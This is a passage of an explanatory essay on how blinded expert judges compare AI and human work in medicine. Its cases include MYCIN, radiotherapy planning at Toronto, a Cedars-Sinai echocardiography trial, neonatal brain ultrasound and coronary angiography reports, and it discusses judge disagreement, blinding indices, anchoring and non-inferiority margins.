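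The judges did not have the laboratory's answer either. In one case, probably the same one, two of the eight rejected MYCIN's drugs for tuberculosis. If so, these were false rejections by judges who had settled on another diagnosis. Yu and colleagues attribute some of MYCIN's success to its checking for rare diseases every time. The clue to tuberculosis, a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before the patient came to hospital, was easy to overlook.

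Checking prescriptions against the organism that caused the infection has its own faults. A doctor who gave every patient five drugs might pass every time while doing needless harm. Doctors also get no credit for covering a second organism that was just as likely when they had to decide. The check is useful alongside the acceptance rate because the two measures have different weaknesses. MYCIN did well on both, which is stronger evidence for the program than its two-rating lead over the best faculty member.

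Neither standard tests how a prescriber chose the drugs. Chandrasekaran wanted evaluators to examine a system's intermediate conclusions and the structure of its reasoning, partly to estimate whether the approach would work in larger fields. Judges in the first MYCIN evaluation had answered questions about some of these steps. The third evaluation omitted those questions, which saved the judges a good deal of time. A printout of MYCIN's reasoning would in any case have revealed which prescription came from the computer.

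### Disagreement among the judges

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, checked how reliable the 800 judgements were. *The Problem of Evaluation* contains the results. Letsinger first looked for judges who had contradicted themselves. In 15 instances, a judge had rejected a prescription identical to their own. In another 22, a judge had given different verdicts on identical prescriptions for the same patient.

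These 37 inconsistent judgements are 4.6% of the total, or nearly four for each prescriber, while only two acceptances separated MYCIN from the best faculty member. The true number of careless or wavering verdicts is probably higher, since the check works only where two prescriptions match. One likely cause was the rating form, which showed the dose of each drug although the team had asked the judges to rate only the choice of drug. Some judges apparently rejected a prescription because of its dose. Organisers can run this kind of check without giving the judges more work if some solutions are identical.

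Disagreement between judges was a much larger problem, even though all eight were published specialists reading the same case summaries. Letsinger counted a prescription as undecided if three, four or five judges accepted it, since neither side then had two thirds of the votes. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 were undecided, compared with about 71 expected if the judges had tossed coins. Letsinger also found that pairs of judges gave the same verdict on an average of 59.1% of the prescriptions, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses.

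The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so the team could not have removed most of it by setting aside a few odd ones. Differences in the judges' strictness didn't explain it either, since pairs of judges with similar overall acceptance rates agreed no more often than pairs with different ones. (Strictness can matter a great deal in other studies. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, from 2025, one clinician marked 9.15% of an AI model's suggestions as errors, while the other three averaged 0.68%.) Letsinger also looked for rival schools of thought and found two small groups of like-minded judges, but they accounted for little of the disagreement.

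The 59.1% is a rough figure because several prescribers often recommended the same treatment. The 100 prescriptions included an average of 4.2 different ones per patient. When four prescribers made the same recommendation, a single disagreement about it between two judges counted four times.

Disagreement on this scale limits how high any acceptance rate can go. Suppose that half the judges insist on one drug for a patient, half insist on two, and each side rejects the other's choice. No prescription can win more than half the votes, so a perfect doctor and a merely competent one would both score 50% on that patient. As judges' verdicts become more random, all the prescribers' scores move towards the middle, and real differences between them become harder to detect. Yu and colleagues expected that more routine cases would have produced more agreement. But those cases would also have been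 easier for the weaker prescribers, which tends to hide differences too.

Later research on AI and antibiotics has often lacked this information. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review that covers older models such as GPT-4, found that the models agreed with specialists about 50% of the time on average in twelve studies of antibiotic use. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the specialists would have agreed with each other. MYCIN's judges matched on only 59.1% of verdicts, with just two to choose from. One study in the review did have a human baseline. The models gave harmful or inadequate advice in 13% of cases and the experts in 4%, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

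Letsinger also found a way to have MYCIN's judges rate one another. Each judge had written down a treatment for every patient, and usually at least one of the ten prescribers had recommended the same treatment. Letsinger could count the other seven judges' verdicts on that prescriber's recommendation as verdicts on the judge's own treatment. This worked for 71 of the 80 treatments the judges had written.

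The judges' average acceptance rate was 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. MYCIN's relative acceptance falls from 1.17 to 0.93 when the judges replace the Stanford faculty as the human baseline. The developers compare the judges' average with 58.5% for the ten prescribers, but the 58.5% may be a misprint, since the published totals give 53.5%.

Even so, 69.9% is probably too high. No prescriber had thought of the nine treatments that Letsinger could not match, and the other judges might well have rejected many of them. If they had rejected all nine, the average would have been about 62%, slightly below MYCIN's 65%. The judges may also have had an advantage over the Stanford faculty, who wrote their prescriptions without seeing anyone else's. The form asked judges to write their own treatment on the first page before turning over to rate the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped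 them from turning the page first. A judge who had not thought of tuberculosis could have found drugs for it on the list.

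## Radiotherapy plans, judged before and during real treatment

A team at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto had doctors compare machine and human radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer, first as an exercise on past patients and then to decide what new patients would receive. Chris McIntosh, Leigh Conroy and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 as *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*. In the earlier MYCIN study, judges rated treatment only for patients whose illness was already over.

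### Why a radiotherapy plan has no answer key

Radiotherapy destroys a tumour with beams of radiation, which also damage the healthy tissue they pass through. Someone first outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a CT scan. A planner then chooses the machine's settings, such as the angle, strength and shape of each beam, and these settings are the plan. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes two goals: giving the whole target the prescribed dose and sparing healthy tissue as far as possible. The goals conflict. For a prostate tumour, a generous dose at the edge of the target exposes the rectum beside it to more radiation, but protecting the rectum may leave part of the tumour undertreated.

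Planners summarise a plan in figures such as the average dose to an organ, but two plans with nearly the same figures can put the radiation in different places. Doctors therefore also inspect the dose on the scan, and they often decide by the plan's "look". Baroudi and colleagues call clinical acceptability an ill-defined concept, and no agreed set of figures determines whether a plan is acceptable. In one study they cite, three physicians each chose the better of two plans for 20 head-and-neck cases and were unanimous in only half of them. If each physician always picked one of the two plans, any two physicians agreed on average in about two thirds of the cases, somewhat more than MYCIN's judges did.

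Baroudi and colleagues cite a test of peer-review meetings in which physicians missed 45% of simulated errors in treatment plans. A doctor's approval is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is sound than it might seem.

### Two phases of blind comparison

The Toronto software compared each new patient's scan with those of 99 earlier prostate patients, found the most similar ones and worked out a plan from theirs. Radiation therapists made the human plans in the usual way and, as in the MYCIN trial, every patient had a plan from both. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network's announcement, reports that the radiation oncologists responsible for treatment assessed both plans for each patient without knowing which was which. They rated each plan as clinically acceptable or not and selected the one they would use.

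The first phase included 50 patients who had already finished treatment. The second included 50 who were about to start and who received the plan their oncologist selected. Ridley gives the results for each phase in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*

| | Simulation on past patients | Deployment before treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plans rated acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
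| Machine plans selected over human plans | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The acceptance rates correspond to 46 and 43 plans out of 50. With so few patients, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6. The fall in selection is harder to attribute to chance. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Study shows physicians' reluctance to use machine-learning for prostate cancer treatment planning* gives a p-value of 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty.

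No whole number of patients out of 50 gives 83% or 61%, so the selection rates probably leave some patients out. Hospital Healthcare Europe mentions ten cases in which planning required a consultation with the treating physician, which would have revealed the plan's source. Without those ten, 38 selections out of 46 in simulation and 27 out of 44 in deployment would reproduce all three percentages and the p-value. With those counts, the confidence interval would be 3 to 39 points for the fall and 47% to 76% for the deployment rate, so the oncologists may have had no overall preference for machine plans by then.

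Neither UHN nor Ridley reports how many human plans the oncologists found acceptable. The machine's relative acceptance is therefore unknown.

### Acceptable plans that nobody chose

In deployment, the oncologists accepted 86% of the machine's plans but selected only 61%. For roughly a quarter of the patients, they considered the machine's plan fit to use but did not select it.

A hospital that wants to save time needs to know how often it could safely use the machine's plan, and the acceptance rate is the better guide to that. The machine-based process took a median of 47 hours, compared with 118 for the conventional one. The selection rate matters more when a hospital already has both plans and wants the better one for the patient. But selection only compares the two plans, so reviewers could prefer the machine's plan 72% of the time even if both plans were usually poor.

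The two rates are easy to confuse. Ridley writes that oncologists rated 83% of the machine's plans "suitable" in the first phase, but the accompanying table shows that 83% is the share they selected.

### What could explain the fall

McIntosh and colleagues conclude, in a passage that Ridley quotes, that the main cause was a "change in the perception and preference of the treating physician". Their data show that selection fell without a clear fall in acceptability. The two phases also had different patients, and the number of oncologists rose from seven to nine. One or two newcomers who strongly preferred conventional plans could account for part of the change.

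The therapists might also have produced better plans in the second phase, perhaps because they knew a machine was competing with them. Figures from a 2022 talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team, count against this. UroToday's *Clinical Integration of Machine Learning for Curative-Intent Radiation Treatment* (2022) reports that the machine's plan was superior in about 80% of cases in both phases. When it was superior, the oncologists selected it 92% of the time in simulation and 71% in deployment. This argument depends on how the team decided which plan was superior, which UroToday does not explain.

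Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, gave a more specific explanation in an interview for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021). He said that when the two plans were of similar quality, the oncologists seemed to return to the kind of plan they had used before. This is plausible, since doctors often judge a plan by its look and have reason to be cautious with a real patient. However, Berlin's figures show a 21-point fall even among the superior machine plans. Purdie's explanation accounts for that fall only if many of those plans were just slightly better.

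Distrust of machines is a less obvious explanation, because the oncologists did not know which plan was which and it could have affected their choices only if they had guessed. UroToday reports that the better plan, which the oncologists selected, tended to be the machine's, but that they perceived it as human. They may have chosen plans that looked human, or chosen the better plan first and then assumed that a person had made it.

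McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories for related technology. The fall in selection is more credible because they had no commercial reason to publicise it. The explanation that doctors' perceptions caused the fall, rather than the software, is more convenient for them and has weaker evidence behind it.

A better test would have two oncologists judge the same pair of plans after a coin toss decides whose choice the patient receives. Any consistent difference between the choices that determined treatment and those that did not would then be due to the stakes.

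After the study, the hospital made machine planning routine. UroToday describes more than 100 later patients. The software made two plans for each, and about 80% of the patients were treated with one of them. The stakes were as high as before, so the selection rate in real treatment is not always as low as 61%. Doctors may have grown used to the machine plans, or been less willing to ask for a human plan, which would take longer.

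### Proton therapy and a similar fall

A Dutch team found a similar fall in proton therapy, which uses protons instead of X-rays. In *Clinical implementation of deep learning robust IMPT planning in oropharyngeal cancer patients* (van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024), an oncologist, a planner and a physicist compared plans for throat cancer without knowing their source. Planners had adjusted the machine's plans by hand, so the study tested AI with human help. The reviewers preferred the machine-based plan for all ten past patients but for only nine of 15 new ones. They considered the plans comparable for four of the other six.

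If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is in the same direction as the Toronto result. An interim abstract, *Clinical implementation of deep learning automated robust IMPT planning for oropharyngeal cancer*, had reported a preference for the machine-based plan in five of the first six new patients and concluded that this matched the results for past patients. The results for the next nine patients were different.

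Doctors sometimes prefer automated plans even for real treatment. In *Toward fully automated multicriterial plan generation*, Voet, Dirkx and colleagues (2013) offered physicians an automated and a manual plan for head-and-neck patients who were about to be treated. The physicians may have known which plan was which, but they still chose the automated one in 32 of 33 comparisons, mainly because it spared healthy organs better. The planners did not know in advance whether their plan would be compared with an automated one, so they were less likely to put in special effort.

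### Doctors judging their own outlines

The outlines drawn before a plan can be used to test whether experts favour their own work. *Clinical acceptability of automatically generated lymph node levels and structures of deglutition* (Maroongroge, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) studied outlines of lymph node regions in the neck, where cancer may have spread without showing on a scan. Five oncologists at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas each outlined seven regions in three patients, making 105 outlines in all. More than six months later, all five compared each of these with an AI system's outline of the same region, without knowing the source of either. Each oncologist therefore judged their own work in a fifth of the comparisons and a colleague's in the rest.

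The oncologists preferred the AI outline in 47% of the 525 verdicts and the human one in 17%, and accepted either in the other 36%. They preferred their own outlines to the AI's only 18% of the time. The totals imply that they preferred a colleague's outline to the AI's about 16% of the time, so they barely favoured their own.

This is reassuring for blind tests in which judges might be shown their own past work. It does not show what would happen if they recognised it, and a difficult treatment decision is probably easier to remember after six months than the outline of a lymph node region.

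The AI also had an advantage, because it had learned from these same oncologists. The team trained a first model on their 105 outlines and used it to outline 32 more patients. A junior doctor corrected those outlines, and the team trained the final model on them. The oncologists may have liked the AI's outlines partly because the AI followed their hospital's style. Doctors at another hospital might have found more to correct.

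In a second blinded test, each oncologist rated both sets of outlines for three patients, one of whom they had outlined themselves. They considered 92% of the AI's outlines and 82% of the human ones usable without edits, for a relative acceptance of 1.12.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In the more recent studies, doctors accepted nearly all automated plans, but whether they preferred them varied. *Qualitative Blinded Clinical Assessment of Automated and Manual IMPT Plans* (Huiskes, Astreinidou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable blinded result. It tested software that works through a fixed list of goals in order of priority, without machine learning. Three oncologists compared the software's proton plans for 30 past head-and-neck patients with the manual plans those patients had received. They accepted the automated plan in all 90 verdicts and the manual plan in 88, a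 relative acceptance of 1.02, but they preferred the automated plan in 88 of the 90 comparisons and never preferred the manual one. Because nearly all plans of both kinds were good enough to accept, the acceptance rates barely reflected this preference.

The two rejected manual plans had already been used to treat patients. In each case, only one of the three oncologists objected.

Two other comparisons from 2025, which may have lacked blinding, also found high acceptance. In *Evaluation of deep learning-based automated radiotherapy planning for early-stage lung cancer*, two oncologists accepted every automated plan for 16 cases. One preferred the automated plan in ten cases and called another a tie, while the other preferred it in only six, so the software would have won with the first oncologist as the only judge and lost with the second.

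In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three doctors reviewed plans for 20 patients and approved 58 of 60 automated plans and 55 of 60 manual ones. On a separate rating scale, they scored four automated and 12 manual plans as "unacceptable", so they had evidently approved some plans that they also rated unacceptable. Clearer approval guidelines should have prevented this. Relative acceptance is 1.05 based on the approvals and 1.17 based on the ratings, although the doctors and the plans were the same.

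The largest of the recent trials, ARCHERY, recruited more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the AI planned treatment to a high standard in over 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. The announcement does not include a rate for human planners by the same standard, so the lower prostate figure could mean either that the software is weaker on prostate cases or that the criteria for them are stricter.

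*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch proton team accepted the machine-based plan for all 78 patients over 28 months of routine use. Planners had again adjusted the plans by hand, and the reviewers knew how the plans had been made. The 78 exclude four patients whose anatomy, for example dental fillings in the path of the beams, led the team to plan entirely by hand. Ten of the accepted plans missed the written target of 98% tumour coverage, with values between 97.5% and 97.9%. An automatic check would have failed all ten, but the reviewers judged them good enough to treat the patient.

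## Medical images read by AI or by staff

In the radiotherapy comparisons, every patient had both a machine plan and a human one. The 2022 proposal instead sends each task to one randomly chosen solver. The closest real match is a trial of heart scans at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, reported in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023). The trial randomly assigned 3,495 scans to a first reading by either an AI system or a sonographer, the specialist who normally records and measures ultrasound scans. A cardiologist then revised each reading without knowing whether the AI or a sonographer had made it.

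### Ejection fraction and the design of the trial

An ultrasound examination of the heart usually consists of 60 to 120 short videos. Doctors use it, among other things, to measure the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out with each beat. If the ventricle holds 120 ml when full and pumps out 70 ml, the ejection fraction is 70/120, or 58%, which was also the average among the patients in this trial. A low value can lead a doctor to stop a patient's chemotherapy or to consider implanting a defibrillator.

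To measure it, a sonographer picks a suitable video and traces the inner wall of the ventricle at its fullest and its emptiest. Software calculates the volumes from the outlines. The tracing is subjective, so two careful people often get different results.

The trial used scans the hospital had recorded in summer 2019. The 25 sonographers had an average of 14 years' experience and the ten cardiologists had 13. The AI was trained on 144,184 videos from Stanford's hospitals and none from Cedars-Sinai. The trial assigned 1,740 scans to the AI and 1,755 to the sonographers. A cardiologist opened each scan in the hospital's usual software, with one tracing already in place, and adjusted the tracing where necessary. The cardiologists were masked judges who had agreed to take part and knew that some of the tracings came from an AI.

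The cardiologists corrected readings as they ordinarily would, and He and colleagues derived the verdict from the size of each correction. They called a correction a "substantial change" if it moved the ejection fraction by more than 5 points, for example from 58% to 52%. A reading without a substantial change can count as accepted, so the acceptance rate is 100% minus the rate of substantial change. Unlike the lead expert in the 2022 proposal, the cardiologists did not accept or reject readings themselves, so they did not have to decide what "acceptable" meant.

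### Fewer corrections for the AI

The cardiologists substantially changed 292 of the AI's readings (16.8%) and 478 of the sonographers' (27.2%). The acceptance rates are therefore 83.2% for the AI and 72.8% for the sonographers, a relative acceptance of 1.14. The AI also leads under a stricter threshold than the one He and colleagues used. If only unchanged readings count as accepted, the rates fall to 36.8% and 30.6%, and relative acceptance is 1.20.

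A 5-point rule applies equally wherever a correction falls on the scale. Moving a reading from 64% to 58% rarely affects treatment, but moving one from 37% to 34% can, because doctors consider a defibrillator at about 35%. Corrections moved 1.3% of the AI's readings across that threshold, compared with 3.1% of the sonographers'. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because He and colleagues did not plan it in advance, but it concerns the errors that matter most to patients.

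The AI also saved time. Sonographers took a median of 119 seconds to trace a scan. The cardiologists took 64 seconds to check a sonographer's tracing and 54 seconds to check one by the AI.

### How close counts as equal

The 2022 proposal does not define how close the two acceptance rates must be for the AI to count as performing like the expert. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by testing for non-inferiority. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, a 2022 review, describes this as showing that a new treatment is "not substantially worse" than the standard one. The organisers set a margin, the largest shortfall they would tolerate in return for other benefits, such as saving two minutes of a sonographer's time. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2025) emphasises that they must set it while planning the trial. The new treatment is non-inferior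 if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within the margin.

He and colleagues chose a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. The AI would have been non-inferior even if the cardiologists had changed its readings slightly more often than the sonographers', as long as the 95% interval excluded an excess of 5 points or more. The interval ran from 13.2 to 7.7 points fewer changes for the AI, entirely below zero, so the AI was superior as well as non-inferior.

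A finding of non-inferiority means little without the margin. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 specimens each, the machine's acceptance rate was between 6 and 12 percentage points below the technician's. With a margin of 15 points, the machine would count as non-inferior even though it was clearly worse.

The heart trial's 5-point margin was generous. He and colleagues had expected substantial changes to only 8% of the sonographers' readings, so an AI with a true rate of 12% could have passed in a large enough trial. They justified the margin by the natural variation between repeated readings, but that variation is in the ejection fraction itself, whereas the margin applies to the share of readings that cardiologists changed. The weak justification did not affect the outcome because the AI clearly outperformed the sonographers, but it could have if the results had been closer.

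### Measuring whether the cardiologists could tell

After finishing each scan, the cardiologist guessed whether the first reading came from the AI or a sonographer, or answered that they were unsure.

| Actual source | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 1,755 |

He and colleagues summarised these guesses with Bang's blinding index, which has a separate value for each arm of a trial, meaning each group of items from one source:

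$$\text{blinding index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all items in the arm}}.$$

The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number. It is (557 − 427)/1,740 = 0.075 for the AI's readings and (573 − 418)/1,755 = 0.088 for the sonographers'. The text of the trial report swaps these two values. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) recalculated the index from data supplied by the trial investigators and got 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers, which confirms the swap.

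Researchers usually consider blinding good if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, and both values are well inside that range. However, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe such cutoffs as ad hoc. The 95% intervals for the two values, 0.04 to 0.11 and 0.05 to 0.12, both exclude zero, and the cardiologists were right in 57% of the cases where they committed to an answer. The statement by He and colleagues that cardiologists "were not able to distinguish" the two sources is therefore slightly too strong, since they could do so a little better than chance.

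*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of the index. One is that "unsure" answers pull it towards zero, and the number of these answers depends partly on how the question is asked. In a heart-procedure trial that Petroff and colleagues were running, 29% of patients at one hospital said they did not know which treatment they had received, compared with 72% at another. Leaving out the unsure answers in the Cedars-Sinai trial raises the index to 0.13 for the AI and 0.16 for the sonographers. These higher values would be right only if the unsure cardiologists could have guessed as well as the others.

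The index also misleads when judges favour one answer. If they guess "AI" for 80% of the items from each source, the index is 0.6 for the AI and −0.6 for the humans. This looks like a serious failure, although the judges cannot tell the sources apart. Petroff and colleagues prefer to subtract the share of human items that judges attribute to the AI from the share of AI items that they attribute to it, which gives zero in this example. At Cedars-Sinai, the cardiologists guessed "AI" 975 times and "sonographer" 1,000 times, so they showed no such preference. When they made a guess, they attributed 57% of the AI's readings and 42% of the sonographers' to the AI, a difference of 0.14.

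### Where the AI's advantage lay

The AI's lead was largest when the cardiologists were unsure of the source. The table gives the average correction to the ejection fraction, in points.

| Cardiologist's guess | AI's readings | Sonographers' readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1.85 | 3.56 | −1.72 |
| Right | 3.64 | 4.00 | −0.36 |
| Wrong | 3.38 | 3.82 | −0.44 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. For correct guesses, the 95% interval runs from 0.98 points in the AI's favour to 0.31 points in the sonographers' favour.

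Cardiologists do not seem to have become harder on the AI once they recognised its work, though these figures might suggest it. The AI's lead was also small when they guessed wrong and took its reading for a human one. They corrected the AI's readings by similar amounts on average, 3.64 points when they believed an AI had made them and 3.38 when they believed a sonographer had.

A better explanation is that the cardiologists guessed the source after making their corrections. A tracing that needed no changes gave them few clues, so they probably answered "unsure", which put many of the AI's best readings in that row. Asking for the guess before the correction would avoid this, but it would also make the judge think about the source just before judging.

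The AI's advantage was close to zero in two major subgroups, although He and colleagues describe it as consistent across all of them. On poor-quality images, the average correction was 4.22 points for the AI and 4.27 for the sonographers. For Black patients, it was 3.91 and 4.00. Both subgroups were small enough that the data would fit a true lead of about one point for either the AI or the sonographers, so the trial does not establish whether the AI helps with these patients.

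### Anchoring on the first reading

People who start from someone else's answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A cardiologist who would have put the ejection fraction at 50% may leave a tracing unchanged if it gives 54%. The acceptance rate then partly measures the judge's reluctance to make changes.

He and colleagues could estimate how strong this effect was because a cardiologist had already read each scan in 2019 for the patient's care. The new final reading differed from the old one by more than 5 points in 50.1% of the AI group and 54.5% of the sonographer group. Two cardiologists reading the same scan separately therefore differed by that much about half the time, while a cardiologist revising a first reading changed it by that much in only 17% to 27% of cases. Many of the first readings that the cardiologists accepted would probably have failed the 5-point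 rule if the cardiologists had read the scans from scratch.

Anchoring affected both groups, so it does not by itself explain why the AI did better, though it could if the AI's tracings were more persuasive, perhaps because they looked neater. But the cardiologists' final readings were closer to the 2019 ones in the AI group than in the sonographer group, with an average difference of 6.29 points compared with 7.23. They should have been further away if the AI had drawn cardiologists away from their own judgement. The AI group also had fewer substantial differences on this measure, although its lead was 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 7.8) rather than 10.4.

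Each 2019 reading is another cardiologist's opinion, not ground truth. The readings probably also started from a sonographer's tracing, as is usual, and any resulting bias should have favoured the sonographer group.

MYCIN's judges avoided most of this problem by writing down their own treatment first, but that takes longer. A quicker compromise would be to have cardiologists measure a random tenth of the scans without seeing a first reading.

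### One heartbeat and the scans left out

The AI can measure every heartbeat in a video, and clinical guidelines recommend averaging over several beats. Sonographers rarely have time for this, so an average over many beats would have revealed the AI. He and colleagues therefore showed the cardiologists the AI's tracing of a single representative beat. They also had the AI use two camera angles instead of one on the same share of scans as the sonographers did.

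Because of the shared format, which the 2022 proposal also requires, the trial tested a reduced version of the AI. It may have underestimated the full version, particularly for irregular heart rhythms, where one beat can differ a good deal from the next. A quarter of the patients had a record of atrial fibrillation, the most common serious rhythm disorder.

The choice of scans may have favoured the AI. He and colleagues left out 274 of the 3,769 scans (7%) because a sonographer could not trace the ventricle. The AI did not have to attempt these, and it had no lead on the poor images that remained. In *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review of AI in heart ultrasound, Heo, Lee and Chang (2026) warn that the share of unusable scans may be higher in ordinary practice. In one study they cite, an automated system could report an ejection fraction for only 61% of scans from handheld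 devices.

Heo and colleagues also note that the Cedars-Sinai trial took place at a single site and that some of its authors are inventors of the technology. They worry that busy doctors will accept a machine's output without proper scrutiny, which they call automation bias. Judges in a blinded trial don't know which readings are the AI's, so the trial cannot show how much they would defer to a reading labeled as the AI's.

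### Brain scans of newborn babies

In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with ultrasound scans of newborn babies' brains. They built an AI that picks out the standard views from a video and decides whether the baby has a severe lesion, such as heavy bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled chambers, a build-up of fluid, or periventricular leukomalacia (PVL), damage to the white matter beside those chambers.

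The human solvers were nine junior radiologists with one or two years' experience. Three senior radiologists received the views and diagnosis from either the AI or a junior, chosen at random. They guessed the source before making their own diagnosis. They changed 42 of the AI's 757 diagnoses and 158 of the juniors' 762. The acceptance rates were therefore 94.5% for the AI and 79.3% for the juniors, and relative acceptance was 1.19.

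The blinding was better than at Cedars-Sinai. The seniors guessed right 407 times, guessed wrong 378 times and were unsure 734 times. Lin and colleagues report a blinding index of 0.007 for the AI and −0.031 for the juniors. The minus sign must be a mistake, because the seniors made 29 more right guesses than wrong ones, and the AI's index accounts for only about five of those 29. The other 24 give the juniors an index of +0.031, which is still very low.

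After the seniors' corrections, the babies' final diagnoses were about equally accurate in both groups, matching the reference diagnosis in 97.5% of cases in the AI group and 97.9% in the junior group. The AI's benefit was to the seniors, who had less to correct and needed a median of six seconds per case instead of eight.

Lin and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy separately, on 199 babies from the hospital where they developed the AI and 356 from three other hospitals. Sensitivity is the share of severe cases that a reader detects, and specificity is the share of other cases that the reader classes as not severe.

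| Reader | Sensitivity, same hospital | Sensitivity, other hospitals | Specificity, same hospital | Specificity, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.5% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| Junior radiologists | 87.5% | 71.8% | 85.1% | 92.4% |
| Mid-level radiologists | 81.3% | 71.7% | 98.7% | 97.6% |

The rates imply that only 42 of the 555 babies had severe lesions, so the sensitivities are uncertain. Every severe case the AI missed was PVL, which made up just 1.5% of its training cases.

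Overall, the AI was wrong for 7% of the babies, the juniors for 11%, and the mid-level radiologists, with three to seven years' experience, for 4%. If mid-level radiologists had provided the human baseline, the AI might well have had the lower acceptance rate. But it would have missed fewer severe lesions than they did at the three other hospitals, where they missed more than a quarter. Counting revisions gives missed lesions and false alarms equal weight, and most of the AI's errors were false alarms.

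The juniors' acceptance rate is also hard to reconcile with their accuracy. The seniors changed 20.7% of the juniors' diagnoses and ended up in almost complete agreement with the reference, so the juniors should have been wrong in nearly a fifth of cases, but their error rate was 11%. The juniors may have worked less carefully in the trial, or the seniors may have changed details other than whether a lesion was severe. If so, the AI had an advantage, because it made only the simpler diagnosis.

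The judges were not fully independent of the AI either. All five senior radiologists recruited for the study had labelled images to train the AI. The three judges apparently came from this group, so they were assessing a system trained partly on their own work, as in the comparison of lymph node outlines at MD Anderson. Two of the five also supplied the reference diagnoses, because brain MRI was not consistently available. The AI, the judges and the reference diagnoses could therefore all have missed a lesion that ultrasound specialists tend to overlook.

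Anchoring seems to have been weaker in another part of the study, in which the juniors re-read the cases a month later with the AI's help. They corrected 62 of 68 earlier mistakes and kept the right answer in all 17 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. But the AI was weak at detecting PVL and helped little with it. The nine juniors missed PVL 24 times on their own and 20 times with help.

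### Coronary angiography, where the AI lost

The AI did worse than the human baseline in a study of coronary angiography, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the heart's arteries and films it with X-rays to find narrowings. Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, trained an AI on 203,808 of these videos from the Montreal Heart Institute and had it write reports. Two cardiologists watched the videos of 288 patients alongside a single report from either the AI or the operator, the cardiologist responsible for the original report. The team put both kinds of report into the same format, with set ranges for the severity of each narrowing, so that the wording would not reveal the source.

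The two readers were the judges here, and they made 365 evaluations. They rated 76% of the AI's reports and 88% of the operators' reports as usable (ideal or acceptable). Allowing for chance, the AI's rate was between 5 and 20 percentage points lower. The three studies of medical images compare as follows, with unrevised readings counted as accepted in the first two.

| Images | AI accepted | Humans accepted | Relative acceptance | Human baseline |
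|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound | 83.2% | 72.8% | 1.14 | First readings by sonographers with an average of 14 years' experience |
| Newborn brain ultrasound | 94.5% | 79.3% | 1.19 | First readings by radiologists with one or two years' experience |
| Coronary angiography | 76% | 88% | 0.86 | Finished reports by cardiologists with at least five years' experience |

The Montreal baseline was probably the hardest to beat, because the AI's unreviewed reports were compared with human reports that had already been checked. An X-ray technologist makes the first assessment there, and the cardiologist reviews and corrects it before it enters the patient's record. In the two ultrasound studies, the judge saw the humans' unreviewed first attempts.

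The operators may also have been more expert than the judges, who needed only one year's experience. Judges saw at most six videos of each patient, and some operators could have seen more. When a judge objected that an operator had reported something that was not there, the finding may have been visible in a video the judge had not seen.

### Missed narrowings and invented ones

The judges flagged an invented finding in 17% of the AI's reports and 14% of the operators', a difference that could easily be due to chance. They flagged an important omission in 24% of the AI's reports and 16% of the operators'. That difference could also be due to chance, but other results suggest that omissions are the AI's main fault. The judges found that 67% of the AI's reports correctly identified the most important narrowing, compared with 89% of the operators'. According to Harrabi and colleagues, when the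 judges found an AI report unacceptable, the reason was almost always a missed narrowing near the start of a major artery.

Most of these omissions came from the software's reporting threshold. The AI estimates the probability of serious narrowing in each part of each artery, and the report includes a narrowing only if that probability is at least 50%. In the left main artery, which supplies much of the heart, this threshold catches 51% of serious narrowings, and 68% of the warnings are correct. A threshold of about 5% would catch 87%, but only 32% of the warnings would be correct. Lowering the threshold would replace many omissions with false warnings, so the acceptance rate might not improve.

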